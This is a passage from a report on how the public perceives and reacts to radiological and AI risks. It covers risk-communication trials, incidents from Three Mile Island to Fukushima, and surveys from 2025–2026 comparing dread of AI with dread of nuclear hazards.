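| Official advice is credible | 33 and 39 | 66 |
| Would stop sheltering when told to | 47 and 44 | 68 |
| Would return home after decontamination | 17 and 39 | 54 |

The first two improvements were statistically significant, but the third was not. Only 44 of the people in the table had the leaflet, and some may have wanted to please the researchers. Even so, explaining the reasons for advice seems to help. One participant who did not have the leaflet could not see how a shower would help with smoke that people had already breathed in.

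Bodas, Ragoler and colleagues ran a much larger randomised trial with 1,802 Israeli adults (*The Effect of Risk Communication on Public Behavior to Non-Conventional Terrorism*, 2021). Participants read about a chemical, biological or dirty bomb attack on a train, and some then received official advice. The advice roughly halved the odds of a stronger intention to go to hospital (odds ratio 0.47). If half of a group would otherwise have planned to go, the advice would cut that to about a third.

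For the dirty bomb alone, the ratio was 0.63, just short of statistical significance. But the advice significantly reduced the intention to go to hospital among people who read about the dirty bomb on a news site, so the weaker overall result for the dirty bomb isn't good evidence that advice fails for radiation.

The advice had little effect on how threatening people found the attacks, and trust in the authorities fell slightly even among those who received it. Officials may therefore be able to keep hospitals from overcrowding without making people much less afraid. It is unclear whether advice could also get people to return to shops and offices in a reopened district while they are still afraid, because the trial included no questions about avoiding places for months.

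### Information before an attack

Neither trial shows whether information given in advance would reduce fear or avoidance, because participants received it after the imaginary attack had begun. *Effective strategies for communicating with the public*, a UK Health Security Agency review of evidence from real events, found no studies of communication before an event. One survey in the review covered 969 people who attended seminars on radiation after the Fukushima accident. They were less worried immediately after the seminars, but the survey doesn't show how long this lasted.

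A more basic problem with advance information is that people ignore it. According to *Mass Casualty Decontamination Guidance and Psychosocial Aspects of CBRN Incident Management*, only 33% of participants in the UK and 22% in Israel remembered reading emergency booklets their governments had sent. Gauntlett, Amlôt and Rubin (2019), in *How to inform the public about protective actions*, describe a programme that offered free iodine tablets, which protect the thyroid gland in a radiation leak, to residents near three nuclear plants in Michigan. About 5% of nearly 80,000 people collected them.

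Knowing the plan may not be enough either. In one survey that Gauntlett and colleagues reviewed, 55% of parents said they would try to collect their children from school during a nuclear attack, even if they knew where the children were and how the school would evacuate them. In other studies, people said they would be more willing to stay indoors if they knew their families were safe or could talk to them, so a working phone network might help these people stay inside more than another leaflet would.

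## What people did after real radiation and contamination incidents

In the trials of leaflets and official advice, people said what they would do after a hypothetical attack. Real incidents are fewer and less controlled, but they provide evidence of how people actually behave.

Officials and journalists often call any strong reaction panic. Four reactions are worth keeping apart:

- Panic is desperate flight, or something like it, by people who have stopped weighing the consequences or thinking about anyone else.
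- Worry is a feeling, and people may do nothing about it.
- Precaution is a limited step to reduce a risk, such as leaving town for a few days or asking for a test. A precaution can be excessive without being panic.
- Lasting avoidance means shunning a place, a product or a group of people after the danger has passed. In the Los Angeles model, this reaction causes most of the loss.

### Three Mile Island and Ginna

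On 28 March 1979 a cooling failure at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania melted about half of a reactor's core. The containment building held in nearly all the radioactive material. People in the surrounding region received an average dose of about a thousandth of a rem, and researchers have not established that anyone died from the radiation.

The official story of the Three Mile Island accident changed from day to day. In J. Samuel Walker's history, *Three Mile Island* (2004), the chapter on Thursday is titled "The Danger Is Over for People Off Site", Friday's is "Going to Hell in a Handbasket", and Saturday's is "You're Causing a Panic!"

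On the Friday after the Three Mile Island accident began, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and pre-school children within five miles of the plant to leave, which covered a few thousand people. According to a later telephone survey for the NRC, an estimated 144,000 people left, roughly four in ten of those living within 15 miles. The geographers Donald Ziegler, Stanley Brunn and James Johnson used the term "evacuation shadow" for the departure of people who had not been advised to leave.

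Leaving was a fairly sensible precaution given what people knew. They had heard that the reactor might explode, and officials were contradicting each other. A few days with relatives was a minor inconvenience compared with being caught in a large release. Most of those who left were home within a week or two.

The clean-up at Three Mile Island lasted until 1993 and cost about $1 billion. The plant's other reactor, which the accident had not damaged, stayed shut until 1985. But in two separate studies, economists compared house sales near the plant before and after the accident and found no measurable fall in prices. This doesn't fit well with the 15% fall assumed in the Los Angeles model. The comparison is imperfect because a dirty bomb would leave contamination to clean up, whereas the land around Three Mile Island was not contaminated in any way that mattered to a buyer.

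Nearly three years after the Three Mile Island accident, on 25 January 1982, a tube burst in a steam generator at the Ginna nuclear plant near Rochester, New York, and some radioactive steam escaped. The operators declared an emergency, stopped the leak within hours and had the plant running again that spring. Nobody told residents to leave, and the accident had no comparable aftermath.

Signal value, or what an accident suggests about how dangerous reactors are, explains the difference better than ratings of dread and unfamiliarity. Those ratings can't explain it because they describe nuclear power in general, so they apply to both accidents. At Ginna, a known kind of fault occurred and the safeguards dealt with it in an afternoon, so people had little reason to think reactors were more dangerous than they had supposed. They had more reason to think so after Three Mile Island, where the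 operators did not understand for hours what was happening to their reactor.

There are also more ordinary explanations. Ginna's core did not melt, so the accident was less serious. By 1982 Americans had already lowered their opinion of nuclear power, and the industry had few new projects left to lose.

### Reactor orders before 1979

American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only two in 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident. This timing makes it doubtful that the accident ended reactor building in the United States, though people often cite that as its largest ripple effect. Devanney argues in the combative blog post *the anti nukes scuppered nuclear* that reactors had become too expensive by 1975 and that the industry was dead before the accident.

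Hultman and Koomey (2013) found that 40% of US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the Three Mile Island accident. Power Magazine's *THE BIG PICTURE* lists the industry's troubles in the early 1970s: weak forecasts of electricity demand, difficulty raising money, slow state approvals and competition from coal. By 1983 utilities had delayed or cancelled 100 units, nearly 45% of the capacity they had ordered, and had spent about $10 billion on the cancelled ones.

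The other 60% of cancellations came afterwards, and some may well have been due to the accident. It brought new safety rules, which made half-built plants slower and more expensive to finish. It may also have prevented a recovery in the 1980s.

Poberejsky and Gex (2024) go much further in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*. They argue that the accident halted the growth of the US reactor fleet and stifled innovation, and that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power could have avoided 2.3 million premature deaths. They start from a national goal of 1,000 reactors by 2000. But the country ordered only two in 1978, far too few to reach that goal, so most of the shortfall can't be due to an accident in 1979. The accident also didn't stop France from building most of its reactors in the following decade.

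The accident probably made an already bad situation worse, which is a much smaller ripple effect than people usually describe. This is a reason to check how an industry was already doing before blaming its decline on public fear.

### Dread before and after Chernobyl

By luck, Timothy McDaniels had given a risk questionnaire to 22 graduate students in Pittsburgh a few weeks before the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986. In late May he gave it to 19 other students on the same course, and to 36 people from a daycare centre, a consulting firm and a middle-class neighbourhood. McDaniels (1988), in *Chernobyl's Effects on the Perceived Risks of Nuclear Power*, reported these average ratings on seven-point scales:

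| Rating of nuclear power | Students before | Students after | Everyone after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dread | 5.36 | 5.84 | 5.96 |
| Severity (how certain an accident is to kill) | 5.52 | 4.84 | 4.71 |
| Unknown to those exposed | 4.86 | 4.21 | 4.78 |
| Overall risk | 4.00 | 4.36 | 3.92 |

After Chernobyl, the worst accident in the history of nuclear power, people dreaded nuclear power more but thought an accident less certain to kill. McDaniels attributes the second change to news reports, which had documented relatively few deaths by late May. Dread and perceived severity usually rise and fall together when researchers compare hazards, but here the accident apparently increased dread while the low early death toll reduced perceived severity.

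The evidence is weak, though, partly because different students were surveyed before and after the disaster. With groups this small, the changes in dread and severity are each only a little larger than one standard error, so chance could easily have produced either. McDaniels instead used a rank-based test and got a p-value of 0.06 for dread, which he accepted was not decisive. He also wondered why the ratings had moved so little so soon after the disaster, and suggested that Chernobyl may have confirmed what people already thought.

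### Goiânia

The accident most like a dirty bomb happened in Goiânia, Brazil, in September 1987. Two men took a radioactive source from an abandoned radiotherapy clinic, hoping to sell it as scrap. It broke open, and families passed around pieces of the material because it glowed blue in the dark. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) described what followed in *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988).

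Four people died, and 28 suffered radiation burns. The authorities monitored about 112,000 people, in a city of roughly one million, and found contamination on or in 249 of them. According to an inquiry by Brazil's National Nuclear Energy Commission, 74% of those monitored had come voluntarily because they were afraid of radiation. If that share applies to all 112,000, about 83,000 people came because they were afraid, more than 300 for each person found contaminated.

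Getting checked for radiation was a reasonable precaution that took each person only an hour or two. People could not see or feel whether they had been near the material, and some who had handled it were already dying. But 83,000 people taking the same precaution can overwhelm those operating the radiation meters, who at first had much more urgent work to do.

After the contamination in Goiânia, sales of Goiás state's main products, including cattle, cereals and cotton cloth, fell by a quarter. Some people discriminated against residents of the city, even their own relatives. Neither reaction did much to protect anyone, because clothing made from Goiás cotton posed no danger and the authorities needed to take measures over soil and fruit only within 50 metres of the main contaminated sites.

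The fall in trade is close to the 25% discount assumed for outside customers in the Los Angeles model. But the Brazilian figure covers the value or volume of a whole state's sales, most of them from places far from the accident, so in that respect the model seems to understate the effect. The IAEA gives no duration beyond "the period after the accident", and it published its report within a year. Goiânia is therefore evidence that buyers will shun safe products, but it doesn't support the assumption that investors will stay nervous for ten years.

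Impact Assessment's *Social and economic impact of the radiological accident in Goiania, Brazil* describes fieldwork two and eight months afterwards, and calls the case a classic example of public perception, rather than the event itself, causing painful and costly responses. That goes a little too far. Four deaths and seven demolished houses were part of the event, and about 90% of the city's inhabitants told the Commission's inquiry that their living standards and circumstances at work had not significantly worsened. (The Commission was also in charge of the clean-up, so it had some interest in a reassuring answer.)

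Under political and public pressure, officials added to the cost by setting the radiation levels for evacuating houses and restricting access at roughly a tenth of the lowest values that international bodies recommended. The IAEA attributes the large volume of waste, more than 275 lorry loads, to these strict limits.

During the clean-up, crews turned off the clicking sound on their radiation meters when residents were near, because the clicking frightened residents. People whose houses had been contaminated couldn't see whether the houses were clean, so they judged by whether the workers would accept a glass of water or a cup of coffee. The Commission encouraged its staff to say yes, and thought this made official statements more credible.

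The IAEA links the psychological impact to Chernobyl, which had happened the year before. Brazilians had recently learned from the news what radiation could do, so the same accident might have frightened them less if it had happened before Chernobyl.

### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, in the weeks after the attacks of 11 September, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The spores had most of the qualities that make radiation frightening: they were invisible, their effects were delayed, few people knew anything about them, and they could arrive in an ordinary envelope.

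The FBI later put the direct economic damage at more than $1 billion, a large sum for an incident that killed five people. Much of it came from closing and cleaning buildings. A Senate office building was shut for three months, and the Washington postal centre where two of the victims had worked was shut for more than two years.

The public's behaviour was milder. A Harvard polling team led by Robert Blendon found in November 2001 that many people were taking simple precautions, such as opening mail carefully, but few had obtained antibiotics. The number of items Americans sent by post fell by only about 2% in the next financial year, and a recession probably caused some of that drop.

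People at real risk often did less than doctors wanted. Health officials advised about 10,000 people who might have inhaled anthrax spores to take antibiotics for 60 days. In a later government survey, only about 44% said they had done so. Side effects put some off, and others no longer thought they were in danger.

People frightened by the anthrax letters in 2001 might still have opened their mail because it was hard to do without. It brought bills and, for many people, wages. Avoidance seems to depend on how easily people can find a substitute as well as on how afraid they are. Shoppers can replace beef from one Brazilian state with beef from another, but no other post office delivers the same letters.

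### Polonium in London

Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian intelligence officer, died in London on 23 November 2006 after drinking tea laced with radioactive polonium-210. Investigators found traces of it in hotels, a restaurant, offices and a hospital. The theory predicts serious alarm, because the hazard was invisible, deadly and almost unknown to the public, and someone had deliberately brought it into the centre of a city of more than seven million people.

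After the Litvinenko poisoning, Rubin and colleagues telephoned 1,000 adult Londoners. King's College London's *Litvinenko poisoning caused limited public concern* (2007) reports that only 11.7% thought their health was at risk, and 80% thought the official response had been about right. The researchers found the low concern surprising, given how much people usually fear radiation. Several people compared the case to a James Bond story.

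People who saw the Litvinenko poisoning as espionage, or as an attack on one man, were less likely to feel in danger. According to NEJM Clinician, the odds of feeling at risk were 2.7 times as high among people who thought the poisoning was terrorism, and 5.9 times as high among those who thought it targeted the public. If 10% of people who thought Litvinenko was the only target felt at risk, an odds ratio of 5.9 would mean that about 40% of those who thought the public was the target felt at risk.

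The survey can't show which belief came first. People who were already frightened might have concluded that the public was the target. But the researchers' preferred explanation, that beliefs about the target influenced fear, makes sense because a murder with a single intended victim gives strangers little reason to expect another.

A clear message also helped. Londoners knew little about polonium, and recognition of most official statements ranged from 15% to 58%. But 71% recognised that anyone who had not been in a contaminated place faced no risk. That message gave nearly everyone in the city a reason not to worry.

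Digital Health's headline, *Thousands call NHS Direct in poisoning fear*, is more alarming than its article. The article reports almost 700 calls to the health service's advice line between the Thursday Litvinenko died and the following Monday, or roughly one call for every 10,000 residents. The website received about 5,000 visits.

Health teams identified people who had been in the 11 most contaminated places and offered them a urine test. *Epidemiology of internal contamination with polonium-210 in the London incident, 2006* (2012) found traces of polonium in 139 of the more than 700 people tested, none of them at a level likely to cause harm. About one in five people tested showed contamination, compared with about one in 450 in Goiânia.

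This difference doesn't prove that Londoners were calmer, because officials in Goiânia screened anyone who came to a stadium, while those in London chose whom to test. Still, 11.7% of adult Londoners would be well over half a million people, and very few of them seem to have done anything more than worry.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. No one died of acute radiation sickness. In 2018 the Japanese government accepted that radiation had contributed to one worker's fatal lung cancer.

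Far more deaths were connected with the evacuation. *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher than the Radiation Risk?* reports that on 12 March the government told everyone within 20 kilometres of the plant to leave. In April it extended the order to places where people would receive an extra 20 millisieverts (2 rems) or more in a year. More than 150,000 people had to move, according to *Implications of the evacuation of hospitalized patients in a nuclear emergency*.

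Staff hurried hospital patients and nursing-home residents onto buses, which interrupted their medical care. More than 50 hospital patients died during the evacuation or soon afterwards from conditions such as kidney failure and hypothermia. None of them had received an excessive dose of radiation. Over roughly the next year, nearly 1,500 evacuees over 65 died from the physical and mental stress of their new living conditions.

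*Public health after a nuclear disaster* describes a study of 1,215 elderly people in care facilities, in which those who were evacuated had 3.37 times the mortality risk of those who stayed. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7 to 6.8, and nobody assigned people to the two groups at random, but evacuation probably explains most of the difference.

The prefecture's count of indirect deaths eventually passed 1,700. But *Symposium on evacuation and shelter-in-place strategies in nuclear disasters* explains that a "disaster-related death" is a legal category, not a medical one. Families have to apply, local committees decide without uniform standards, and some committees have certified deaths without a medical evaluation. Some of the dead had also lost their homes to the earthquake or the tsunami and would have had to leave anyway.

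A rough calculation shows what the evacuation might have prevented. Suppose that all 150,000 people had stayed and that each had received 2 rems. Levi and Kelly's rule of thumb, one cancer death for every 2,500 people who receive one rem, then gives:

150,000 × 2 ÷ 2,500 = 120 deaths

Even if the average dose had been five times as high, the result would be 600, spread over decades. Evacuating everyone therefore probably killed more people than it saved, at least among the old, few of whom would have lived long enough to develop the cancers.

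But officials did not know the doses on 12 March, and the releases could have become much worse. The calculation strongly supports moving frail patients slowly, with doctors and somewhere to go, or sheltering them where they are. It does not count against moving a family with young children, who cope better with a move and have longer to develop cancer.

Public fear only partly caused these deaths. Most people left because the government ordered them to. But fear also caused harm outside the evacuation zone. Later in March, the mayor of Minamisoma, a city partly inside the zone, appealed for help on YouTube because drivers were refusing to bring in supplies.

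The avoidance has lasted longer than in the other cases. Some districts near the plant are still closed. In 2023 the government estimated the total cost of compensation, clean-up and dismantling the reactors at about 23 trillion yen, then more than $150 billion. The European Union kept restrictions on some Japanese food until August 2023.

Japanese shoppers' wariness of food from Fukushima faded slowly. In surveys by the country's Consumer Affairs Agency, the share who hesitated to buy it because of radiation fell from about 19% in early 2013 to about 5% in early 2024. At that rate, the share halved every five or six years, whereas the drop in London Underground travel after the 2005 bombings halved every 45 days.

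These figures are the best evidence so far that stigma from contamination can last a decade. But they come from a much larger release than any dirty bomb could produce, and even in 2013 four in five shoppers did not report hesitating.

### The dispute over panic

Disaster sociologists have argued since the 1950s that mass panic is rare. Enrico Quarantelli, who spent decades interviewing survivors, found that people in fires, floods and explosions usually stayed with their families, helped strangers and left in a fairly orderly way. Planners for radiological attacks have often assumed the opposite, expecting mass flight or a rush on hospitals because radiation scores so high on dread.

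The two sides partly mean different things by "panic." Quarantelli wouldn't use the word for someone who drives 100 miles from a damaged reactor with two children and a packed suitcase, but an official who told only pregnant women and small children to leave might use it for the 140,000 extra people on the roads.

The sociologists' view that panic is rare is open to fair objections. Much of their evidence comes from disasters in which people could see the danger and tell when it was over. Survivors may also remember themselves as calmer than they were. And the sociologists don't count flight as panic if people had a reason to flee, which makes panic rare almost by definition. A hospital with 10,000 healthy people at the door has the same problem whether or not their behavior counts as panic.

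Even so, the five cases fit their view better than the planners' view. None produced mass panic in the strict sense, although individuals may well have panicked.

| Incident | Worry | Precaution | Lasting avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Widespread | About 144,000 people left | None found in house prices; disputed for new reactors |
| Goiânia | Widespread | About one resident in nine had a radiation check | Of the state's products and people, for an unknown time |
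| Anthrax letters | Widespread | Mostly care with mail | Little, though officials kept buildings closed |
| London polonium | About one adult in nine | Few calls for advice | No evidence of any |
| Fukushima | Widespread | Mostly evacuation under orders | Of local food, fading over more than a decade |

The label affects what officials do. If they expect panic, they may hold back bad news or offer reassurances that they later have to withdraw, as happened at Three Mile Island, and people then have good reason to stop listening to them.

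The British focus groups that tested the dirty bomb leaflet also showed little sign of panic. Participants mostly wanted information, and asked how radiation spreads, whether the tap water would be safe and how to tell radiation sickness from flu. Several asked for a map with coloured zones and separate instructions for each.

Some of their plans would still have caused trouble. People said they would fetch their children from school against official advice, flee even if they were outside the affected area, or avoid a treatment centre in case other patients contaminated them. These are poor decisions, but each has a purpose, and most are meant to protect someone.

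In the study by Rogers and colleagues, the 38 people who had not yet seen the leaflet gave these average ratings, out of 100, for how likely they were to follow each piece of advice:

| Advice | First groups (22 people) | Later groups (16 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the cordoned area | 98 | 100 |
| Remove clothes and shower after contact with the smoke | 94 | 99 |
| Go indoors and stay there | 86 | 80 |
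| Go for monitoring if exposed | 83 | 90 |
| Stop sheltering | 47 | 44 |
| Return home after the clean-up | 17 | 39 |

People were very willing to follow advice to protect themselves, but much less willing to believe they could safely stop. Some who accepted the danger had passed still meant to stay indoors another day or two as a precaution.

The scenario realistically made this worse. Officials announced that radiation had fallen to a safe level, and then the news reported that workers had removed several tons of topsoil and that bans on local food and milk remained in force. An "independent scientist" also challenged the official advice. The first groups rated this scientist's credibility at 73 out of 100, more than twice their score for the authorities. People who had read the leaflet gave the scientist 52, less than they gave the authorities.

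The groups were small. Avoiding a cordon is also much easier than moving back into a contaminated district, so some of the gap in people's willingness to do each has nothing to do with trust. But the same gap appeared in Fukushima, where people left within hours and many never returned. Participants in the groups said they would want repeated measurements of their homes and streets before going back, and some wanted a radiation badge to check for themselves.

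## How the public rates AI on dread and unfamiliarity

People can't buy a badge that would warn them of a faulty AI system, but they don't always fear what they can't see, as X-rays show. A few studies have directly measured how people feel about AI.

### Seven digital hazards in Italy

In *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 Italian workers in April 2025, about half of them in IT. The workers rated how risky seven digital hazards were, then rated each hazard from 1 to 7 on nine qualities. The researchers averaged five of these into a dread score, which covers how uncontrollable, terrifying, fatal and involuntary the harm is and how many people are exposed. The other four made up an unknown score, which covers how delayed the harm is, how new the risk is, and how little workers and experts know about it.

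| Hazard | Overall risk | Dread | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of passwords | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Browsing the internet | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

Generative AI was by far the least familiar hazard, but it ranked only fourth on dread, and the workers thought it less risky than everything except browsing. This is probably partly because the definition they read described software that produces text, images or video, with ChatGPT as an example. An AI agent with access to a bank's payment system might have scored very differently.

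Workers who dreaded generative AI more tended to think it riskier (a correlation of 0.47), but how unfamiliar they found it had almost no correlation with how risky they thought it was (−0.05). The workers also disagreed more about its overall risk than about the risk of any other hazard.

The list contained no radiation hazard. But eight of the nine qualities match those in the American survey that Fox-Glassman and Weber ran in 2013, so averaging the American ratings in the same way allows a rough comparison:

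| Hazard | Survey | Dread | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | US, 2013 | 5.6 | 3.7 |
| X-rays | US, 2013 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Motor vehicles | US, 2013 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Generative AI | Italy, 2025 | 4.4 | 4.5 |

On these figures, people dread generative AI less than nuclear power but find it more unfamiliar. The comparison mixes countries and years, and one of the rated qualities differs. The Americans judged whether a hazard kills many people at once, while the Italians judged whether many people are exposed to it. Almost everybody is exposed to AI in some way, so the Italian wording may well raise AI's dread score.

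The Basel Risk Norms, by Hussain and colleagues, include both AI and nuclear energy, so the two can be compared without mixing surveys. However, participants rated AI as a general category, which could mean a chatbot to one person and a killer robot to another.

People also seem to separate AI from ordinary computer threats. In *Revalidation of the Cyber Fear and Paranoia Scale*, 433 adults completed an updated questionnaire on fear of technology, and worries about AI and digital dependence formed a separate factor.

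### The polls of autumn 2026

Americans sounded much more worried in the polls of autumn 2026 than the Italian workers had, though how worried depended on the question.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reported the most alarming result, that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 in 1,000 could reasonably choose "somewhat", so the result doesn't show that most Americans expect a catastrophe.

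People seem to worry more about AI's present harms than about extinction. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report this result from three survey experiments with over 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about extinction made respondents more concerned about it but did not reduce their concern about present harms.

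CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September 2026, reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. In the Quinnipiac poll, where people had to choose between two threats, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous AI agents. The two results are compatible because a person can worry about both threats and still rank one higher.

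Two polls that worded the question differently found that nearly the same share of Americans think AI is developing too fast. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) covers an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 64% said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives corresponding figures of 63%, 19% and 2% for February, with another 16% not sure. The option to say "not sure" apparently drew few people away from "too fast". However, the polls were eight months apart, so a change in opinion could have hidden the effect of the wording.

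The wording mattered much more when pollsters asked whether AI is good or bad. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good (Political Wire, *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society*, 2026). In a Navigator Research poll in early October, 46% viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably (*Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling*, 2026). Someone who likes their own chatbot but fears AI's effect on elections could honestly say that AI is bad for society and that they view it favourably.

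The same pollster had found 42% favourable and 51% unfavourable a month earlier. If that shift is real, general opinion about AI changes far more easily than dread of nuclear power, which was still high 35 years after psychologists first measured it.

Worry about AI has also become partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in the latest figures, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Dread and unfamiliarity alone can't easily explain why only liberals became more worried, since both groups were looking at the same technology. Liberals and conservatives may therefore also draw different lessons from the same AI accident.

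### More frightening than a loved one's illness?

In October 2026 several news outlets reported that Americans feared AI more than a serious illness in the family. The claim comes from an annual survey by Chapman University in California, which asked 1,221 adults in April how afraid they were of a long list of things. The Japanese news blog カラパイア, in *アメリカ人が恐れるものトップ10、AIへの不安が初めてランクイン* (2026), gives the percentages:

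| Fear | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Corrupt government officials | 61.1% |
| The US becoming involved in another world war | 58.0% |
| AI harming the political process | 51.9% |
| A loved one becoming seriously ill | 51.8% |
| A loved one dying | 50.6% |
| Economic or financial collapse | 50.6% |
| AI hurting the economy | 49.7% |

AI harming politics ranked above a loved one's illness by 0.1 percentage points, or about one person in a sample of 1,221. The margin of error for a sample this size is nearly three points either way, so the order of these two is not meaningful. AI hurting the economy ranked below illness.

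Fear of a loved one becoming seriously ill also fell, from 58.9% in Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears Wave 11 High to Low* (2025). If it had stayed at that level, AI would have ranked well below it. In *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI* (Tangermann, 2026), the headline refers to cancer and the text to a terminal diagnosis, although the survey item is a loved one "becoming seriously ill". Tangermann does quote a Chapman sociologist's warning that the top ten "doesn't tell the full story".

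The result is still useful because both AI fears in the top ten are about damage that need not kill anyone, and the usual psychometric questions leave out such damage. In an older survey, respondents rated how much risk AI, nuclear power, medical X-rays and other hazards posed to "human health, safety, or prosperity" (WeLiveSecurity, 2017). That wording would suit a low-casualty AI disaster better than the usual questions because it covers both fatal and other harm.

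### AI and radiation, quality by quality

The table below compares AI with radiation from a reactor or a dirty bomb on each quality that makes up dread and unknown risk. Every entry in the middle column is a judgement, since no poll in this report asked the same question about both. The last column gives any measured evidence about AI.

| Quality | AI compared with radiation | Evidence about AI |
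|---|---|---|
| *Dread risk* | | |
| Causes a feeling of dread | Lower, at least for chatbots | Italian dread score |
| Hard to control | Similar | About 8 in 10 Americans call it highly important that the government keep AI under human control |
| Could cause a catastrophe | At least as high | 73% of Americans concerned about human survival |
| Likely to be fatal | Lower | None; inferred |
| Involuntary | Lower for a chatbot, similar for a bank's AI system | None; inferred |
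| Unfair | Similar | Inferred from distrust of AI companies |
| Threatens future generations | Similar | None; inferred |
| Growing | Higher | 64% of Americans say AI is developing too fast |
| Hard to reduce | Higher | None; inferred |
| Affects the person answering | Higher | 63% of Americans say AI heavily influences their daily routine or will within five years |
| *Unknown risk* | | |
| Impossible to observe | Higher | None; inferred |
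| Delayed harm | Usually lower | None; inferred |
| New | Higher | Italian unknown score |
| Poorly understood by those exposed | Higher | Italian unknown score |
| Poorly understood by science | Higher | Italian unknown score |

The Italian scores are weak evidence for any single row, because each score averages several qualities. The poll on human control is also indirect evidence, because people can think control is important without believing that anyone has lost it. A Minnesota truck driver in the Associated Press report, who fears for his job, did express the feeling that psychologists have in mind: "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

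Radiation is easier to deal with than AI in two ways that could matter after an accident. A meter can show where it is, and it decays. Half of the caesium from the Goiânia accident decayed on its own within 30 years, but a hidden flaw in a computer system doesn't go away with time. Engineers can wipe a machine and reinstall its software from a trusted copy, which helps only if that copy is sound. If the fault is in the AI model itself, every copy has it, and successful tests may only mean that the testers haven't found what triggers it.

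However, people can switch off or replace an AI system, but not a contaminated street. They also usually notice a payment failure at once, whereas a cancer caused by radiation may take decades to appear. Some digital harms emerge slowly, such as when criminals use stolen data months later, but few take decades. Fear could therefore fade sooner after an AI accident than after a dirty bomb.

After an AI failure, the company that built the model would be the obvious one to blame. It would also be the main source of information about what went wrong, but in the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Reassurance from those leaders would probably persuade fewer people than a radiation meter reading does.

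### High concern and heavy use

Many people who worry about AI use it regularly. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 survey in which 65% of American adults had used a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. In the same survey, 64% agreed that AI would undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about a quarter of adults use chatbots daily, yet more people expect AI to have a negative effect on them and on society than a positive one.

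AI use has grown despite public concern. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that the share of Americans who never use AI in their personal lives fell from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025. People also use it for fairly sensitive matters. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) lists health and budgeting among the regular uses.

In the Chapman survey, 46% of weekly AI users feared that it would harm politics, compared with 55% of people who never use it. Combining this with the 65% who use language models weekly gives a rough estimate of the overlap:

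0.65 × 0.46 ≈ 0.30

So around three in ten American adults use AI every week and are afraid of what it will do to politics.

The gap between users and non-users may mean that using AI makes people less afraid, or that frightened people avoid it. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) notes that the data can't show which. The Associated Press poll found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60, and Cirrone (2026), in *Majority of young adults say they are 'more concerned than excited'*, puts the share of worried young adults at 55%. Young adults generally use chatbots more than older adults do, so if familiarity reduces fear, it doesn't reduce it enough to offset whatever else worries them.

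There are several reasons why someone might call AI dangerous and keep using it:

- Telling a pollster that AI is dangerous costs nothing, while giving up a useful tool costs time every day.
- The danger people have in mind is mostly to society. One person who stops using a chatbot does nothing to protect an election.
- People may not feel personally at risk. The Italian workers rated their own exposure to cyber threats as lower than that of people of the same age and IT skill, and IT staff did this the most.
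- People may want the government to act instead. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development.

After the Goiânia accident, by contrast, shoppers thought they could protect themselves by buying beef from somewhere else. Dread changes behavior most easily when a danger seems personal and is easy to avoid. Many people currently don't see their everyday use of AI as a personal danger, and AI is becoming harder to avoid.

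The Italian study offers some evidence on dread and conduct. Carbone and colleagues sorted the workers into four groups by their dread and unknown scores, and asked how often they took precautions such as checking where a link leads before clicking it. These were the average answers on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Group | Dread of digital hazards | Unfamiliarity | Precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Vigilant realists" | High | Low | 4.13 |
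| "Under-concerned optimists" | Lowest | Low | 4.02 |
| "Anxious and uncertain" | Highest | Highest | 3.84 |
| "Concerned bystanders" | Medium | High | 3.53 |

The people with the least dread took slightly more precautions than those with the most. Knowledge seems to matter more, perhaps because people who don't understand a threat don't know what to do about it. This is a correlation, and the more careful groups contained more IT staff. The groups also overlap heavily, scoring 0.10 on a standard measure of how distinct they are, where 1 is perfect separation. But the results don't support the idea that dread of a digital hazard is enough to change what people do.

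### How much the benefits count

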